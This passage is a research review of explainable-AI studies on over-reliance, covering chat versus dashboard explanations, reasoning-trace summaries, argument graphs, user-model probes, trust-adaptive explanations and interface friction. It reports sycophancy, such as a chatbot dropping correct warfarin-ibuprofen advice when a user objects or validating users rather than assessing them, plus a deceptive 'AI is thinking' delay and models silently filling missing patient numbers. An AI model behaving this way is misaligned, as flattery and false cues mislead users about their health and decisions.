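### A drone study with the same numbers

Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, seem at first to confirm the result in a very different setting. Their 57 participants, who all had some experience with AI, checked 20 alerts from a system that detects cyberattacks on drones. The system was right on 14 of them. One group saw only its verdict, one also had a dashboard, and one could question a chatbot built on Llama 3.1. Agreement with the AI was 0.74 with the verdict alone, 0.86 with the dashboard and 0.89 with the chatbot. Relative self-reliance was 0.57, 0.29 and 0.11, respectively.

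These figures are the same as those He and colleagues reported for their control, dashboard and GPT-4 groups. Every standard deviation and test statistic in the drone paper's table of reliance results also matches, as does every average except two. Accuracy with the dashboard is 0.74 in the drone study and 0.65 in the loan study, and accuracy with the chatbot is 0.71 and 0.63.

The match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because the test statistics depend on the number of people and groups, and one study had 306 people in five groups while the other had 57 in three. Nguyen and colleagues don't cite the loan paper or explain the match. Until someone explains it, the drone figures shouldn't count as a second, independent finding, so the case that chat increases over-reliance more than a dashboard depends mainly on the loan experiment.

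### Bicycles and heart disease

Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, gave people a better chance of finding errors. They trained a model to forecast hourly bicycle rentals but deliberately gave it too little data, so it learned some implausible patterns, such as more rentals in high winds. People can tell from everyday experience that this pattern is wrong.

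Forty-two people saw the model's forecasts and charts showing how each factor had affected each forecast. One group could also ask a chatbot about the charts, while the other could read a fixed list of questions and answers. Everyone practiced on 16 forecasts, half of them bad, and learned the true figure after each. They then made new forecasts without the chatbot, the list or any feedback.

Both groups beat the model, whose forecasts were off by 121 bicycles on average. People who had used the chatbot were off by 101, and people who had read the list by 98. In a quiz about the conditions in which the model went most wrong, the chatbot group got 34% right and the other group 31%. Guessing would have got 17% right. None of the differences between the groups was significant.

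Kruschel and colleagues do not expect a much larger sample to change this result substantially. That seems too confident, because on their figures the chatbot could plausibly have reduced the average error by about 10 bicycles or increased it by about 15. People also made only modest use of the help available. Because everyone had the same charts and feedback, the experiment can't show whether the charts helped, or whether people beat the model mostly through common sense about cycling.

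Still, the results show no sign of the harm that He and colleagues found. The practice phase may be the reason, because people who have just seen a model get half its forecasts badly wrong are unlikely to trust its next forecast just because it comes with a clear explanation.

One advantage of chat may be that it keeps the explanation on the case in question. In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) had people with healthcare backgrounds use both a chatbot and a dashboard to examine a model that predicts heart disease. They recruited ten people but could use the answers of only five, so the results are little more than anecdotes.

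Barbu and colleagues do offer one useful anecdote, though. They asked which factor had contributed most to a particular patient's prediction. With the chatbot, four of the five people answered correctly. With the dashboard, all five instead named the factor that mattered most across all patients, because the two rankings appeared side by side. Someone contesting a decision could easily make the same mistake. Suppose an insurer's model generally gives most weight to age, but a woman was refused because of a scan wrongly recorded in her file. If she reads the general ranking, she will argue about her age instead of the scan.

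The chatbot also caused mix-ups. When asked to describe the model, one person described the language model that ran the chat instead of the one that predicted heart disease. In a separate test of six language models for the chatbot's job, some filled in a missing patient number with 0 or 1 without saying so, which could give a user an accurate explanation of the prediction for the wrong patient.

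In Barbu and colleagues' design, the language model only chooses which analysis to run. It never receives the result, which the software displays in a fixed template. The model therefore can't describe the numbers in a persuasive way, which was a risk with He and colleagues' GPT-4 assistant. Testing whether this reduces over-reliance would take a far larger study. All three participants who gave interviews wanted a tool that combined chat with a dashboard.

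### Browsing a reasoning trace

People can also steer an explanation by choosing how much detail to see. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents two views of the long reasoning traces that DeepSeek-R1 produces. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sorts each trace into phases and summarizes each phase in one sentence. The phases are defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking and revising it, and settling on an answer. One view shows them as blocks and the other as a timeline, and in both the user can click through the summaries to the original text.

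Eighteen people used both views and the plain text on traces from a reading question, a math problem and a logic puzzle. They understood the model's reasoning more accurately with either view than with the plain text, and found it took less effort.

This is more encouraging than Schröppel's experiment, perhaps because ReTrace hides the detail until someone wants it, whereas Schröppel's format made the traces longer. But users can follow a model's reasoning without finding the mistake in it, and a mistake is easier to miss if the summary leaves it out.

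An example from Felder and colleagues shows how this could happen. The trace concerns a child saving up for a wallet, and according to the summary of one phase, the model "rigorously verified its initial answer through multiple methods". The methods were redoing the sums, rereading the question, and writing the sums as an equation. The answer was right, but if the model had misread the question, all these checks might have repeated the misreading, and the word "rigorously" would have discouraged the user from opening the text to check.

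### Editing the reasons

An argument graph lets the user change the reasons behind an answer and see how the answer changes. Each argument in the graph has a strength between 0 and 1, and arrows show which arguments support or attack which others. A program combines the strengths to calculate how well supported the conclusion is.

Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, describe several rules for doing this. One of them, called DF-QuAD, starts from a base score, which is how credible the conclusion seems before anyone considers the arguments, and adjusts it in two steps:

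- Balance = (1 − strength) multiplied over all attackers, minus (1 − strength) multiplied over all supporters
- Result = base + (1 − base) × balance if the balance is positive, or base + base × balance if it is negative

Suppose the conclusion is "ibuprofen is fine for you", with a base score of 0.5, and the chatbot answers yes if the final score is above 0.5. One supporter, "it will relieve the knee pain", has a strength of 0.8, and one attacker, "it irritates the stomach", has a strength of 0.4. The balance is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the final score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70 and the answer is yes. If the pain is mild, the woman might lower the supporter's strength to 0.3. The balance then becomes 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, the final score falls to 0.45, and the answer changes to no.

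If the system actually calculates its answer this way, the explanation is faithful, because the graph produced the answer. But it explains only how the graph led to the answer. If a language model supplied the arguments and their strengths, the user still can't see where those came from.

Yin and colleagues study the reverse problem, in which the user names the result she wants and an algorithm finds the changes that would produce it. The algorithm keeps the strengths of the arguments fixed and changes the weight on each arrow, which represents how much an argument should count. It first calculates how sensitive the result is to each weight. In the ibuprofen example, a small change to the weight on pain relief moves the result twice as far as the same change to the weight on stomach irritation. Cutting the weight on pain relief from 1 to 0.375 would lower the result to 0.45.

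This kind of control is valuable when the user is the authority on what she is changing. That is true of film recommendations, which are Yin and colleagues' main example. If a viewer doesn't care about the acting, then acting should count for less, and she knows her own tastes best. The control makes much less sense for drug safety. The same algorithm would find weights that make the chatbot approve ibuprofen, but the existence of those weights is no evidence that ibuprofen is safe.

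Adding a missing argument would help her more than changing weights. If she restores the original strengths and adds "you take warfarin, and the two together can cause serious bleeding" as an attacker with a strength of 0.9, the balance becomes 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.14. The result is 0.43, and the answer is no for the right reason. But the margin is thin. If pain relief had a strength of 0.95 instead of 0.8, the result would be 0.505 and the answer would go back to yes. DF-QuAD lets a strong enough benefit cancel out a serious danger, which makes it a poor way to decide about drug interactions, though it may be fine for films.

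Yin and colleagues tested their algorithm on artificial graphs built to resemble recommendation systems and neural networks, and it effectively reached the results the researchers specified. The tests didn't involve users, so they can't show whether people would add the right argument or just move the sliders until they got the answer they wanted.

### Editing the user model

A chatbot's answer can also depend on what it has inferred about the person asking. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents TalkTuner, an early system that displayed these inferences and let users change them. It ran on a version of Llama 2 that is now several generations out of date, though the approach is less dated.

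While a language model processes a conversation, its internal state is a long list of numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that turns a weighted sum of those numbers into a probability, for example that the user is over 64. Chen and colleagues trained probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status on conversations that language models generated while role-playing different kinds of user. The best probes were right 94–98% of the time on generated conversations not used in training.

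TalkTuner showed the four guesses beside the chat, each with a confidence percentage that changed during the conversation. The user could pin a guess at 100% or 0%. The system then shifted the model's internal state accordingly and regenerated the answer.

The chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but when Chen and colleagues set its guess about the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said that no direct flights existed. A user who saw only the second answer would have no reason to connect it with a guess about her income. By changing the guess and comparing the two answers, she could see that at least one was wrong.

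Nineteen people then used TalkTuner to get advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns of conversation, its guesses about users' age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over the whole conversation, the guesses were right more often for men (70%) than for women (59%). Nearly half the participants found biased answers by changing the settings. One man asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and the chatbot cut it to eight days when he set his socioeconomic status to low. A woman got better answers when she set her gender to male, which she said made her sad.

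Participants strongly wanted to see the user model (6.1 out of 7) and to control it (6.0). Five were uncomfortable seeing what the chatbot had inferred about them, and seven worried about privacy. These concerns aren't really an argument against the display, since the inferences may affect the chatbot's answers whether or not users can see them.

The study examined attitudes and bias but did not measure whether people became better at rejecting wrong answers. Most participants were students or researchers, who may be unusually keen to experiment with settings. A pinned answer may also exaggerate the bias, because the system shifts the internal state by a fixed amount, which could be more than a real conversation with a poorer user would shift it.

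A user model can also include guesses about what someone wants to hear. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write down their assumptions about the person who sent a message. For messages about personal conflicts, including posts asking whether the writer was in the wrong, the most common two-word phrase in the models' answers was "seeking validation". Such assumptions could help explain social sycophancy, in which a model affirms people's feelings and actions when it should assess them.

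These assumptions often don't match what people want from a machine. Cheng and colleagues wrote 48 questions that hinted at a wish for reassurance. People thought the asker mainly wanted reassurance or sympathy 94% of the time when they imagined the questions being asked of another person, but 58% of the time when they imagined them being asked of an AI. Cheng and colleagues suggest that language models don't account for this difference because they are trained on conversations between humans.

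They also trained probes for nine such assumptions and used them to adjust the models' internal states, much as TalkTuner does. Turning down the assumption that the user wants emotional support made the models less likely to validate whatever the user had said. But turning up the assumption that the user wants objectivity made their answers vaguer and more hedged, the opposite of what Cheng and colleagues had expected. So a slider marked "objective" might not have the effect its label suggests, and its designers would have to test it before giving it to users.

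Adjusting the assumptions had weak and inconsistent effects on factual mistakes, including failures to correct false beliefs about cancer. Cheng and colleagues think this may be because the adjustment can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. Even if the woman on warfarin told the chatbot that she wants facts rather than comfort, it might still leave out the interaction.

Cheng and colleagues leave it to future work to let people see and correct these assumptions. One obstacle is that asking a model to write out its assumptions can make its next answer more sycophantic. A system might avoid this by listing the assumptions separately from the answer, but then the list might not match the assumptions that shaped the answer.

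### When the chatbot backs down

The simplest way to steer a chatbot is to tell it that it's wrong. If it has made a mistake, it may correct itself, so the user has successfully contested the output. But a sycophantic model may also abandon a correct answer. Suppose the chatbot correctly tells the woman to avoid ibuprofen. She replies that she has taken it before without trouble, and the chatbot apologizes and says that a short course should be fine, which puts her in more danger than before she objected.

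When a user disputes a chatbot's answer and the chatbot changes it, the change is evidence of a mistake only if the chatbot does this more often when it is wrong than when it is right. A chatbot that always changes its answer is useless as a second opinion, because the user ends up with her own view on everything she disputes. How much harm this does depends on how much she knows. For example, an expert and a beginner might each dispute 20 answers to yes-or-no questions, with the expert right in 15 cases and the beginner in 4. If the chatbot always changes its answer, the expert ends up with 15 right answers and the beginner with 4. If it never does, the expert ends up with 5 and the beginner with 16. To work for both of them, the chatbot has to respond to the reasons people give, not to how firmly they insist.

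Cheng and colleagues' test questions include a mild form of this pressure, in trivia questions where the user adds a wrong guess or doubts the right answer. Changing the models' assumptions about what the user wanted made little difference to how often they went along with the user. But in one of the two Llama models, accuracy on trivia fell as Cheng and colleagues strengthened the assumption that the user knew more than the model. The effect was small, but it suggests that a confident user may get worse answers by sounding well informed.

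This affects how people should challenge a chatbot. Asking "Are you sure?" gives it no new information, only a hint that the user is unhappy. If she says "I take warfarin. Does that change your answer?", she gives it a fact it may have missed without revealing which answer she hopes for. She can also check for sycophancy by opening two new conversations, saying in one that she thinks ibuprofen is safe for her and in the other that she thinks it isn't. If the chatbot agrees both times, its agreement isn't evidence either way, and she should ask the pharmacist.

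## Experiments on explanations that the system adapts to the user

Some researchers have built systems that deliberately adapt the explanation to the user but leave the answer alone, unlike a sycophantic chatbot, which adapts its answers without being designed to. Such a system would give the woman on warfarin the same "yes" or "no" as everyone else, but would choose which reasons to show her based on what it had inferred about her.

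The most direct evidence that adapting explanations to users reduces mistakes comes from experiments that adjusted explanations to how much participants trusted the AI at that moment. Participants made better decisions. But the researchers had to ask them how much they trusted the AI, because attempts to infer this from session records mostly failed. The participants also didn't choose the adjustment themselves.

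### How a system adapts

An adaptive system estimates something about the user, chooses an explanation that fits it, observes the user's response and updates its estimate. *Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, COMPASS, which explains work plans for teams of robots and people, for example on a building site. It can't observe a user's attention or understanding, so it assigns probabilities to different levels of each. It then picks the level of detail, tone and format that the user is most likely to accept.

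In one scenario, an AI expert first gets a detailed technical paragraph. Feedback from other experts then changes the tally for paragraphs from 29 acceptances and 8 rejections to 34 acceptances and 57 rejections, so COMPASS switches to a step-by-step list. Late in the day, it estimates that her attention is low and cuts the explanation to a few bullet points. The scenario shows that the software behaves as designed, but not that these changes help anyone. A tired expert is more likely to miss a mistake, and the shorter text may leave out the detail that would have revealed it.

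The goal of the loop matters as much as its accuracy. COMPASS is designed to produce explanations that users accept, which may not be the ones that help them spot mistakes. *Contextualized Dynamic Explanations* (Liu, Li and Briskin, 2026) proposes a system in which the person doing the explaining sets the goal. The system would monitor signs of understanding and trust, such as the questions people ask, and treat questions that stray from the goal as out of scope. This is sensible for a science article, but if an insurer's goal were to get customers to understand a refusal, the system could treat a question about an error in the file as out of scope.

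It also matters whether the system estimates a user's knowledge, personality or trust, because these change at different rates. Knowledge changes fairly slowly, and a short quiz can test it. Personality is even more stable, and researchers usually measure it with questionnaires. Trust can fall sharply after a single bad answer, so a system that responds to trust has to keep measuring it.

### Adapting to what people know and notice

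Liu and colleagues illustrate how an explanation could adapt to a user's knowledge with a finding that coffee may reduce the risk of type 2 diabetes. The general public would read about how coffee might help the body use insulin, healthcare professionals about the size of the effect, and researchers about the methods. The paper proposes this approach but reports no experiment. The example also shows that simplifying an explanation can remove grounds for doubt. A general reader needs the size of the effect to decide whether the finding matters to her, but she could ask for it only if she realized it was missing.

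Vázquez and colleagues tested whether readers could tell who an explanation was written for. Five academics with computer science backgrounds sorted 72 explanations by intended reader: AI expert, domain expert (such as a finance manager) or non-expert. They were right 49.8% of the time for a construction project and 62.4% for a farming one, compared with 33% for guessing. They did worst on the explanations for non-experts, correctly identifying 36.7% and 23.3% respectively. The study had only five raters, and an explanation can suit its reader without looking tailored. Still, if academics often can't tell who a text is for, an ordinary user is unlikely to notice that a system has adapted it to them.

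In a separate survey, 32 people rated an explanation, chose the detail, tone and format they preferred, and then rated a new version. Because they chose these settings themselves, this was closer to a user-steered explanation. For the construction project, 40 of the 96 ratings went up, 30 went down and 26 stayed the same. One reason for the mixed results may be that the settings were hard to recognize in the text. Of the 19 people whose first explanation was meant to be detailed, 12 called it a summary.

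*Learning from How Users Interpret* (Munduku and Negre, 2026) reports a much clearer benefit from changing only the order of an explanation's sentences. The 122 participants first read six pieces of information about each of four everyday choices, such as a phone plan and a meal-kit service, and wrote about each choice. Software measured which kinds of information they mentioned and how prominently. Later they read recommendations for outings, such as a concert or a cooking workshop, each with a six-sentence explanation. The sentences came in one of four orders, and participants answered two questions about each explanation after it disappeared from the screen.

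| Order of the sentences | Questions answered correctly | Said they would accept the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Based on the person's own earlier writing | 86.5% | 39.3% |
| Based on another participant's writing | 66.0% | 41.0% |
| Based on everyone else's writing | 63.9% | 45.9% |
| Chosen by a language model that had the person's profile | 73.0% | 45.9% |

This is a very large effect for rearranging six short sentences, and someone should replicate it before a company builds on it. The scores also partly reflect memory, because the text was gone when the questions appeared.

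Understanding more did not measurably change how many recommendations people accepted, though the estimate is imprecise. The personal order could plausibly have done anything from lowering acceptance by 19 points to raising it by 6, compared with the order based on everyone else's writing. The experiment can't show whether people became better at rejecting bad advice, because a recommendation such as going to a concert can't be judged objectively wrong.

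One advantage of reordering an explanation is that everyone still gets all the information. But if the system starts with what a person usually notices, the points she usually overlooks will come last. If the woman on warfarin tends to think about cost and convenience, the sentence on bleeding might come at the end.

Munduku and Negre cite two earlier studies that give other reasons for caution. In a 2012 study by Tintarev and Masthoff, personalized explanations made people more satisfied but less effective at making decisions. A 2024 study by Nimmo and colleagues found that few of the personal characteristics examined were related to how well people understood a system.

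### Adapting to people who like to think

Need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, seems to affect how people respond to help. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (De Jong, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on average, but mostly among people with a high need for cognition.

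This makes it hard to know whom a system should target. If it makes only the people who benefit most stop and think, it will help those who already enjoy thinking and leave the others to accept its mistakes. If it makes everyone do so, it will annoy people who dislike thinking without helping them much. An alternative is to give people with a low need for cognition a different kind of help, such as an explanation that takes less effort to check.

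A personality score probably isn't enough to decide this. In a later experiment by de Jong and others, people engaged with cognitive forcing when they felt able to work out the answer alone and otherwise relied on the AI's suggestion. The same doctor might welcome a prompt to think for herself when diagnosing a sore throat but ignore it when diagnosing a rare blood disorder, where she needs a second look more.

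### Adapting to trust

*Adjust for Trust* measured trust through self-reports. Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each one, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and stated confidence, gave a final answer, and learned the correct one. Then they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

Lay people answered science questions with two options, and doctors chose among four diagnoses for fictional patients. The researchers simulated the AI, which let them control how often it was right. Its stated confidence matched its accuracy for the doctors and half of the lay people, but it was overconfident for the other half. Lay people working alone got 67% of the questions right, compared with 71% for the well-calibrated AI and 64% for the overconfident one. Doctors working alone got 74% right. So neither always trusting the AI nor always distrusting it was a good strategy.

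The first experiment, which had no adaptation, tested 30 lay people for each version of the AI and 20 doctors. When doctors initially disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. The trust groups for wrong and correct diagnoses don't match exactly, but pairing them gives a d′ (how well doctors told correct diagnoses from wrong ones) of about 0.9 at both high and low trust, while c (their reluctance to accept a diagnosis) falls from 0.94 at low trust to 0.19 at high trust. Trust seems to have changed how readily doctors accepted advice much more than how well they judged it.

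The next two experiments added explanations by GPT-4o. In each, separate groups of the same sizes as before saw no explanations, explanations every time, or explanations only at a chosen level of trust. In one experiment, that level was 4 or below, and the explanations were three or four sentences supporting the AI's answer. In the other, it was 9 or 10, and people saw a counter-explanation, which restated the AI's answer and gave one or two reasons why it might be wrong. For example, the AI diagnosed laryngitis in a seven-year-old with a sore throat, and the reason for doubt was that pain in the tonsil might suggest tonsillitis.

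The table gives the improvement over people who saw no explanations, at the moments when the adaptation applied. The ranges cover the three combinations of task and AI.

| | Supporting reasons at low trust | Counter-explanations at high trust |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance | 13–31% lower | – |
| Over-reliance | – | 10–23% lower |
| The two rates added together | 9–38% lower | 19–36% lower |
| Final accuracy | 10–19% higher | 8–20% higher |

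Most of the improvements at low trust and all of those at high trust were statistically significant. But the paper doesn't say whether the figures are relative changes or percentage points. For doctors who accept 26% of wrong diagnoses, a relative cut of 23% would lower that rate to 20%, while a cut of 23 points would lower it to 3%.

The figures seem somewhat more likely to be percentage points. If the AI is right in about half of the disagreements on two-option questions, reducing the combined rate by 38 points raises accuracy by 19 points, and 38 and 19 are the largest figures in the first column. On that reading, under-reliance fell by more than the combined rate in one of the three settings, so supporting reasons must have led people there to accept at least four more of every hundred wrong answers.

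Showing the explanations every time worked less well. Doctors were less accurate when they always saw supporting explanations, and people who highly trusted the overconfident AI did worse when they always saw counter-explanations than when they saw none. The researchers suspect that always showing supporting explanations exposes people to so many misleading ones that they stop trusting any of them.

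A further experiment used a real language model, Llama 3.1, with 30 lay people in each group. The model answered each science question ten times, and the most common answer became its recommendation. When people's trust was low, they saw reasoning from a run that gave this answer. When their trust was high, they saw reasoning for the other answer, if any of the ten runs had chosen it. People therefore saw an objection only when the model's runs had given different answers, whereas the two-sided explanations in Palod and colleagues' experiment contained objections to every answer.

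| | No adaptation | Adapted to trust | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance at low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% | −20.7 | −32% |
| Over-reliance at high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% | −14.0 | −25% |
| The two rates added together, at low or high trust | 83.5% | 68.2% | −15.3 | −18% |
| Final accuracy, at low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% | +9.4 | +16% |

Subtracting the third row from 100% gives H − F, a simple measure of discrimination. People accepted right advice more often than wrong advice by 16.5 percentage points without adaptation and 31.8 points with it.

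That improves decisions, but it doesn't prove people became more discerning. Moving someone away from an extreme can widen this gap even if d′ stays the same. Doctors with low trust accepted about 32% of right diagnoses and 8% of wrong ones, a gap of 24 points. With the same d′ and no bias toward accepting or rejecting, the gap would have been 36 points.

Counter-explanations may have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, rather than only making them more likely to reject the AI's answers. In at least one setting, the combined rate of over-reliance and under-reliance fell by more than over-reliance alone, so people also rejected fewer right answers. Perhaps a weak objection reassured them. For instance, the AI correctly answered one question by saying that water dissolves salts because of its strong polarity, and the only objection in the counter-explanation was that a low pH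 might help with certain salts.

The results come from few people, though. After the researchers averaged each person's rates and excluded anyone with fewer than three relevant cases, most groups had under ten people at low or high trust. The adaptation may also have changed who had low or high trust later in the session, so the compared groups may have differed in other ways. And people who saw supporting reasons had to wait 15 seconds before answering, so some of the benefit may have come from the wait.

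### Guessing how much someone trusts the AI

Few chatbots ask people to rate their trust after every answer. The researchers therefore tried to estimate it from the session so far, using five methods. One of them updates an estimate after each problem:

- New trust = r × (+1 if the AI was right, −1 if it was wrong) + (1 − r) × old trust

The trust estimate starts at zero, and r sets how much the latest result counts. If r is 0.3, one right answer raises the estimate to 0.3, and a wrong one then lowers it to −0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = −0.09.

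The researchers tuned the methods on 45 sessions and tested them on 30 others. The best estimate had a correlation of 0.51 with the trust people reported, which accounts for about 26% of the variation. No method had an F1 score above 0.5 for detecting low or high trust. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases that are detected, so a score of 0.5 could mean that half of the detections are wrong and half of the real cases are missed.

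All five methods also used information about whether the AI's answers were right, which a chatbot usually doesn't have. With that information, the chatbot could have corrected its wrong answer about ibuprofen without estimating the woman's trust. Better methods might estimate trust from her wording or hesitation time, but these are ambiguous, since a quick acceptance doesn't always mean trust.

Asking people to rate their trust would be more accurate, and it also lets them know that the system is tracking it. In a check with the science questions, people who rated their trust after each problem got 61.9% right, and people who didn't got 60.2%, so asking seems to do little harm. Answering thirty times in a row would be tiresome, but a system could ask occasionally.

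### Better decisions that may not be one's own

Participants in *Adjust for Trust* reported their trust, but the researchers decided how the system would respond. This did little harm in the laboratory, where participants earned ten cents for each correct answer and so wanted the same result as the researchers. Outside the laboratory, a company may have other reasons to change what people accept. The paper gives the example of a company that worries more about doctors accepting wrong advice than rejecting right advice, because accepting wrong advice could leave the company liable. Such a company could set its system to raise more doubts than a doctor would choose.

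A counter-explanation gives a trusting user facts to weigh, even if she didn't ask for them. Supporting reasons do the same when the answer is right. But GPT-4o was instructed to write a convincing case for every option, correct or not, so a doctor who rightly distrusted a wrong diagnosis would have received a well-written argument for it. That argument could have harmed her patient, even though average accuracy rose.

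The design that is hardest to defend showed people the message "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the recommendation when their trust was low. It gave them no reasons, and the AI did no further reasoning. The researchers hoped that people would trust the AI more if they believed it was reasoning more deeply.

The message did not noticeably reduce mistakes or improve accuracy. If it had, the result would have been worse for autonomy, because people would have accepted more advice because of something false. By most accounts that is manipulation, even when the advice is good. A forced pause of the same length, used when trust was high and accompanied by an open request to consider the advice carefully, did reduce over-reliance. The two delays came at different levels of trust and different points in the task, so comparing them isn't a fair test of honesty against deception, but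 these results give no sign that a designer would gain anything by deceiving people.

The paper says that its methods are not meant to manipulate users and encourages designers to disclose that a system is modeling trust. It doesn't test whether the adaptation still works after such a disclosure. It would be useful to test this, and also to let people choose the adaptation in advance. Researchers could afterwards ask whether people approved of what the system had shown them and could give their own reasons for the decision. If accuracy rose and most people endorsed the adaptation once they understood it, that would be a fairly good case that the better decisions were also their own.

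### Who gets the prompts to think

In professional work, the choice may not belong to the user. De Jong asks whether the system, the organization or the professionals should decide who gets prompts to reflect. A trainee doctor might learn more if the AI held back its diagnosis until she had made her own, while an experienced colleague might find this tedious or take it as a sign that the hospital doubts her competence. Adapting the prompts to each doctor might solve this, but the system would then have to assess her competence, which would give her less control over her own development.

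Each answer has its problems. The system would often misjudge people if it estimated competence as poorly as these methods estimated trust. An organization knows who its trainees are, but it may drop prompts that take time because it wants faster decisions. Professionals know their own work best, but someone who trusts the AI too much is unlikely to ask for more reasons to doubt it.

A reasonable compromise would be for the organization to set a default for trainees, with a clear end date, and let experienced staff choose for themselves. Both groups should be able to see and dispute any estimate of their competence, since it could easily end up in a performance review.

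De Jong points out that people who see the same prompt repeatedly may learn to click through it, and that people who reflect only when prompted may lose the habit of reflecting on their own. Most experiments last a single session, so they can't detect either effect. In *Adjust for Trust*, for example, the science questions took about 15 minutes and the diagnoses about 20. To find out whether adaptive explanations improve people's own judgment or replace it, researchers would have to test people months later without the AI.

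## Interface problems and the methods tried against them

A designer can change how people read an answer by changing the layout or the steps for everyone, without modeling individual users. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use software, have tried this against four common problems: people see the answer before they have thought about the question, they skim the reasons, they get more text than they can check, and warnings make them doubt everything. Many of the remedies deliberately add effort or delay, known as friction.

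### Deciding before the answer appears

If the woman on warfarin sees "yes" before she has thought about her medicines, she may anchor on it, which means she starts from that answer and adjusts too little. Having her decide before she sees the answer is meant to prevent this.

*Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that offers to write text only once the user's draft contains a position and an argument for it. In the study, 398 people wrote a short essay on the four-day workweek. One group had no AI, another had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had the test chatbot, which only coached them until their draft met the condition. In the fourth group, the writing feature unlocked at a time copied from someone in the third group, whatever the person had written. Comparing the last two groups should show whether thinking first does more than waiting.

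Everyone then judged eight passages on the same subject without AI, four of which contained a planted error. People who had needed to take a position first were faster at checking the passages than the other two groups that had used AI, but only about as accurate at spotting errors as people with the copied delay. Across all four groups, people caught 49% of the flawed passages, so there was plenty of room to improve.

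People who first took a position reported more effort and spent longer writing than those with the ordinary chatbot, but total time did not differ significantly. Text copied from the AI made up 27% of their essays, compared with 47% for the ordinary chatbot. It made up 25% for people who had the same delay but did not take a position first, so a delay alone may be enough to reduce copying.

The comparison with the copied delay has two weaknesses. Su and colleagues recruited that group later instead of assigning people to it at random, and 34 of its 94 members never got the writing feature, 14 of them because of a software fault. The experiment measured how people checked other passages afterwards, which is related to, but not the same as, rejecting a chatbot's bad advice.

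Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tested six kinds of friction. Twenty-four people wrote paragraphs of 50 to 80 words with each kind, with an ordinary chatbot, and without a chatbot. One kind had people draft their own tentative reply after each prompt before the chatbot answered. This added the least frustration of the six and raised people's sense of owning the text by about one point out of five. It did not clearly improve their memory of what they had written, though most of the other kinds did.

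With each of the six kinds of friction, people took longer on average to write the paragraph than they did without AI. This is a serious drawback for a tool people use to save time.

A first guess also helps only if the user knows something relevant. Asking the woman to list her medicines first would probably help more than asking her to guess.

### Questions in place of reasons

Another of Chen and Gero's designs replied only with questions, such as whether the user had considered some other point. People's sense of ownership rose from 2.0 out of 5 with the ordinary chatbot to about 4.3, and they later recalled 78% of what they had written, up from 38%. The task took about six minutes instead of about three. One participant who already knew what they wanted to argue was frustrated at getting more questions instead of supporting information.

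People naturally remember sentences they wrote themselves, so better recall doesn't show better judgment. Chen and Gero did not test whether the questions helped anyone reject a wrong answer.

Asking users questions works better in some subjects than in others. *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* (2026) describes ArtBot, which prompts people for their own interpretation of an artwork instead of giving them a curator's text. Users often paused to consider their own view, which is a good result when there is no single right answer. But the usefulness of ArtBot's replies depended on how specific the users' input was, so beginners may get less out of it than people who know the subject.

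The woman on warfarin can't answer "What could go wrong if you took ibuprofen?" because she lacks the necessary knowledge. A better question is "What other medicines do you take?", since she knows the answer and the chatbot may not have it. Once she answers, the chatbot should state the danger plainly, because making her work it out would do little to respect her autonomy.

People may tolerate a coaching style better than designers fear. In Su and colleagues' experiment, only 46 of the 98 people who unlocked the writing feature by taking a position then used it. However, the interface stayed in coaching mode until they switched, so inertia may explain part of this result.

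### Help with parts of the problem

A system can also help with parts of a question and leave the rest to the user. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with showing people two candidate answers. Lay people answered difficult questions, with help from GPT-5-mini on those where the model was least confident. On the 122 questions in the final test, people working alone were right 28.4% of the time and the model 37.7%.

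When people saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each, they were right 38.3% of the time. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right, but by only 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, and the smaller gain could easily be chance. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a sign of over-reliance. Participants also tended to anchor on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

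The smaller gain of 5.3 points may still matter because the model was wrong on most of these questions. If the gain is real, it accounts for about a third of the total improvement. The experiment was too small to establish whether two candidate answers help people when the model is wrong.

In the other design, the model split each question into about nine subtasks and answered them. People supplied answers where its confidence was below 80%, and the model then combined everything into a final answer. This help did not show the same imbalance between questions the model had got right and those it had got wrong. It raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on factual questions that people could look up. It did not change accuracy at spotting deception, and it lowered accuracy by 41.7 points on graduate-level science. Each figure comes from 30 questions or fewer.

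Xu and colleagues suggest that subtask help avoided over-reliance because people did not see the model's answers. But they describe a method in which people did see those answers. If so, something else must explain the result. Since the model wrote the final answer, the score measures the person and the model together, and doesn't show that the person could have challenged that answer on their own.

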